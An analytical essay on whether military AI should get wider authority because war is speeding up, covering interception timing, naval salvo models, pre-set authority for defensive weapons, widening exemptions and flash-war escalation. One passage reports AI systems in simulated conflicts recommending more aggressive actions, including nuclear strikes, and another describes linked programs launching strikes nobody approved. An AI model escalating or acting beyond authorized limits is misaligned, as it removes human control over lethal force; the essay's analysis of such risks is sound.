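Suppose a missile comes within a ship's radar range 70 seconds before impact. The radar takes 10 seconds to detect it, an officer takes 30 to decide whether to fire, and an interceptor takes 50 to reach it. The total is 90 seconds, so the ship cannot stop the missile. If software decides in one second, the total falls to 61 and the interceptor might stop the missile.

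A smaller saving might achieve nothing. If the deadline is ten seconds, an officer who decides in 11 is still too late. But software is not the only way to meet the deadline.

| Arrangement | Time needed | Time available | Can the interceptor arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer decides after detection | 90 s | 70 s | No |
| Software decides | 61 s | 70 s | Yes |
| An officer confirms a prepared response in 8 seconds | 68 s | 70 s | Yes |
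| An officer takes 30 seconds, but another ship gives warning 25 seconds sooner | 90 s | 95 s | Yes |

If four missiles arrive together and the officer must confirm each response separately, the fourth confirmation comes after 32 seconds, which is too late. Automated defences are therefore most useful against large, sudden attacks.

Saving a minute makes little difference against most other targets. If a command post moves about once a day and might leave at any moment, the chance that it is still there is 99.3 per cent after ten minutes and 99.4 per cent after nine.

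### Cyber defence and jammed drones

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief presents the case for faster cyber defence as arithmetic. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If attackers need an hour and a security team takes a day to approve a repair, the computers it protects are exposed for 23 hours.

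The tracker times the first attack on anyone, so most organizations have longer than the average suggests. The article's distinction between reversible and irreversible actions is more useful. Somebody loses an afternoon's work if software wrongly disconnects a laptop, but patients may die if it wrongly shuts down a hospital's network. Fast attacks therefore justify automating reversible actions much more readily than irreversible ones.

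Jamming is a good reason to let drones finish an attack by themselves, but it has nothing to do with decision speed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator and become useless when jamming cuts it. A drone that loses its link 600 metres from a tank, flying at 30 metres a second, has to steer itself for the last 20 seconds because the pilot's commands cannot reach it, however quickly the pilot decides.

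The authority required can also be small, because the pilot has already chosen the tank. In 2012 the Department of Defense set this limit for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. If such a weapon lost contact, it could attack only targets that an authorized person had already selected.

### Striking first at sea

Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, made the best argument that speed matters to a whole fleet as well as to a single missile. His maxim was "Attack effectively first", which Isegoria's *The difference between a good officer and a poor one is about ten seconds* (2026) quotes from his book on fleet tactics. As The Naval Review's *Fleet Tactics and Naval Operations* explains, Hughes thought that sailing ships wore each other down with continuous fire, while modern fleets fight in separate salvos, one of which may destroy a fleet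 before that fleet has fired anything.

Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes for Missile Combat*, used a simple model of such fights. Suppose *A* ships each fire *α* accurate missiles at *B* ships, each of which can stop *y* missiles. If *w* hits put a ship out of action, the salvo disables

(*αA* − *yB*) / *w* ships,

up to the size of the fleet. Let every ship fire four missiles, stop two and survive one hit but not two. A fleet of five fires first, and the surviving enemy ships fire back.

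| Enemy ships at the start | Disabled by the first salvo | Ships the first fleet loses to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |

If one of two equal fleets fires first, it wins without losing a ship, when otherwise both would be destroyed. But the advantage is worth only about one extra ship. Five ships can beat six by firing first, but against seven they are left with two ships facing four, and against eight they lose everything.

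Fragile ships make the first salvo more valuable. Wills (2022) notes that Hughes thought warships had lost "staying power", the ability to keep fighting after a hit, since the Second World War. If one hit disables a ship in the example, five ships can beat seven by firing first, but still lose to eight. Better missile defence has the opposite effect. If each ship can stop four missiles, a first salvo between equal fleets achieves nothing.

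Firing first also depends on finding the enemy first. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) uses the Battle of Midway in June 1942 as an example. American carrier aircraft surprised the Japanese fleet from a distance, whereas battleships would have had to come close and lose the surprise. The Americans knew where to wait because they had spent months breaking Japanese codes. If a fleet finds the enemy after a six-hour search, the admiral can usually take a minute to decide whether to fire. The delay matters only if the two fleets find each other at almost the same time.

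The argument does not extend easily to campaigns. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, Japan attacked first and hit all eight American battleships in the harbour. Six returned to service, American shipyards built a far larger fleet, and Japan lost the war. Tangredi, in *Bigger Fleets Win*, concludes that numbers and the ability to replace losses matter greatly in a naval struggle between near-equals. He also offers E = MC² as a metaphor for combat effectiveness, where M is mass and C is speed of attack. Taken literally, it would make speed count for more than numbers, which does not fit his conclusion.

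### Authority set in advance

Even a force with only seconds to respond may need to delegate very little. A Phalanx gun has 1,550 rounds and fires up to 4,500 a minute, so it could empty its magazine in about 21 seconds. A sailor can watch and override it, but an override that takes half a minute would come too late. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) warns that shrinking reaction times may turn supervisors into liabilities. The important human decision is therefore when to switch the gun on and what it may shoot at.

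American rules partly reflect this. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says the Pentagon classifies autonomous weapons mainly by the human operator's role, not by their sophistication. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases are exempt if they fire only at objects and are there to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks". All autonomous weapons must operate within the time and area their commanders intend, or else stop or request further instructions.

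Badly chosen limits can still kill people. A rule that is safe on an empty sea may be dangerous where friendly aircraft are returning to base. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries that ran largely automatically shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.

Burak Oktenli argues in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* that what matters is when people exercise their judgment. His model is Midnight Hammer, the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Planners, not the pilots, had chosen the targets, the weapons and the number of bombs beforehand, and engineers had spent years testing the bomb.

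This was a scripted strike. Oktenli does not claim that it was strictly pre-delegated authority, which would let a commander on the spot choose what to do within agreed rules. In both cases, people make the hard judgments before the operation, when they have time to check them.

He contrasts Midnight Hammer with the 2026 campaign and blames the Minab school strike on the short targeting cycle, but planners had weeks before the war to check the data. His proposal is better than his explanation. He wants every operation to include a point at which someone confirms the data and authorizes the force, and he wants others to be able to inspect that point. Applying this rule to old target lists might have caught the mistake at Minab.

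Oktenli admits that a few well-watched nuclear sites were an easier problem than thousands of targets, and that armies cannot script most operations. Midnight Hammer also provides little evidence about machine speed, since Fordow is a fixed site under a mountain. Phalanx is better evidence that people can set authority in advance for an engagement that lasts seconds, because its designers knew what kind of threat to expect, though not when it would come.

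A launcher that appears for five minutes is a harder case. In an empty desert, a commander could authorize software in the morning to strike any launcher in a certain valley until dusk. In a town, a school bus may stop beside the launcher after the commander has set the rule. Like White's thresholds, the same time limit gives much less protection there, because the harm from a strike can change within seconds.

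Allies may also need time to object. Oktenli points out that NATO members rely on "red cards", which let a national commander refuse to take part in a strike that breaks that country's rules. If the targeting cycle lasts seconds, a commander has no time to use one. Allies could agree beforehand on the conditions for firing missile defences, but they would probably want to see each target before a strike on a town.

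### How narrow limits can widen

Exceptions for urgent cases may widen over time. In 2012 the American directive's exemption for supervised defences covered crewed ships and bases. By 2023 it also covered networked weapons located elsewhere, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. For uncrewed vehicles, the directive does not require the attack to be time-critical. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

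Connecting separate systems creates a further problem. Suppose one program uses radar to detect a rocket and calculate where it came from, a second finds the nearest armed drone, and a third lets the drone recognize launchers. An official might reasonably approve each program as a narrow aid. Once connected, however, the programs can respond to an incoming rocket with an attack on foreign soil that nobody approved.

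In a related argument for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande say that the software connecting sensors, targets and weapons is becoming the real weapon, and that the Pentagon should extend its definition of an autonomous weapon to include it. The directive would then cover the combined system in the example, even if no single part qualified as an autonomous weapon.

The pressure to automate also comes from the need to save labour. One small attack drone in Ukraine may take three to six people to operate, so an army that wants to fly thousands at once has to use fewer people per drone. The American budget shows how strong that pressure is. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. Vincent reports that the memo setting deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command came exactly two months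 after Hegseth proposed it.

Their account of what rivals have done is less clear. They first say that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Later they say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first statement supports a warning about the future, but if the second is true, Russia has already removed people from part of the kill chain.

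A weapon's authority does not inevitably widen. Phalanx has been in service for more than four decades and still does much the same job. The 2023 directive requires a new senior review if a modified weapon's missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those that officials approved. But that safeguard works only if someone treats a new connection between two approved systems as a new weapon. The case for narrow authority therefore depends on officials reviewing the whole chain and refusing some useful connections.

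### When both sides automate

In "When Speed Kills" (2019), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, examined the dangers that arise when several sides automate. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on how two features of autonomous weapons, greater operational speed and less human control, could affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine speed may make a country lose sooner as well as win sooner.

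The usual analogy, also used by White, is the 2010 flash crash. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how one very large sale of stock-index futures triggered further selling by fast trading algorithms. American share indices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that automated defences could start a similar spiral of attack and counter-attack, a "flash war", before people could intervene.

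In a simple model where each automated strike provokes an average of *r* strikes in return, such a spiral requires *r* to be above 1. If *r* is 0.5, one accidental strike leads to an average total of two, and if *r* is 0.9, to ten. If *r* is 1.5, each round is on average 50% larger than the last, and the tenth reply involves about 58 strikes. Faster replies do not change *r*, but they leave governments less time to intervene. The tenth reply comes after ten hours if rounds are an hour apart, and after ten minutes if they are a minute apart.

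This is another reason to keep authority narrow. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles gives the enemy little to retaliate for, so its *r* is close to zero. Software that also attacks the launch site has a higher *r*, especially if the launcher is on the enemy's territory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI systems in simulated conflicts recommended more aggressive actions than human strategists did, including nuclear strikes. Newer models may behave differently, but a government would have to test that before connecting one to weapons.

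The market analogy has limits. Share prices recovered quickly, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* acknowledges, but deaths in war are permanent. In 2010 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied, and exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades. Enemies at war have no shared institution that can pause the fighting, and a government cannot reverse a strike after it lands.

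However, missiles take minutes to fly and forces run out of them, while a trading algorithm can sell again in milliseconds. A flash war is therefore easiest to imagine in cyberspace or between drones already close together. It is harder to see how two armies hundreds of kilometres apart could fight one in the time it took the market to fall.

Horowitz has since examined the worst case, nuclear war, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He argues that leaders may fear losing a fast conventional war before they have time to think, and might then adopt launch on warning (firing nuclear missiles before the enemy's arrive) or let lower commanders fire without asking them. Leaders who doubt that their nuclear forces could survive a first attack would be the most tempted. Horowitz notes that leaders' beliefs about the speed of war affect their behaviour more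 than its actual speed does. Belief in machine-speed war could therefore be dangerous even if sceptics are right that the speed is exaggerated.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt this danger. Armed forces want weapons that work, leaders dislike giving up control over nuclear escalation, and existing nuclear plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. Software that recognizes a launch sooner could give a leader more time to think, just as the earlier warning in the intercept example let the officer keep 30 seconds. But the extra time would help only if people used it to question the software. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American attack was false. A successor who trusted a better computer might not look for the mistake. Horowitz concedes there isn't yet enough evidence to say which effect will be larger.

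### Better decisions instead of faster ones

Someone who accepts every doubt about speed could still argue that AI should have wider authority because it makes better decisions. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members under great stress reported that it was descending towards them. Software that used the recorded altitude might not have fired. Horowitz argues more generally that tired, angry or poorly trained people make fatal mistakes, and that algorithms might reduce them.

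The argument that software would approve strikes more safely than officers does not depend on urgency. If officers wrongly approve five strikes in every 100 and software wrongly approves one, the software would be safer even with a week to decide. It could spend that week requesting new images and checking them. Evidence that Iran or Hamas survived a very fast campaign is irrelevant to this comparison.

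The case for giving software authority over these engagements needs evidence about error rates. In the DASH 3 trial, 97 per cent of plans were viable, which is a start, but a viable plan can still be unlawful or unwise. A fair trial would give officers and software the same past cases, include deliberate deception, and score the answers against what investigators later established. It would also have to count errors that an enemy could trigger repeatedly.

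The Cipher Brief argues that if people repeat all the software's work, the army loses much of the benefit of using it, and if they don't, their approval may mean little. But a reviewer could check one important thing, such as the date of the newest image, in seconds.

Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, and then less than its performance warrants. Models have improved so quickly that people may already trust them too little for some military tasks and too much for others. A program with a much lower error rate would still need people to supply what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment. The Cipher Brief concludes that when operators cannot really check a system's decisions, more of the responsibility falls on the developers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the system was allowed to do.
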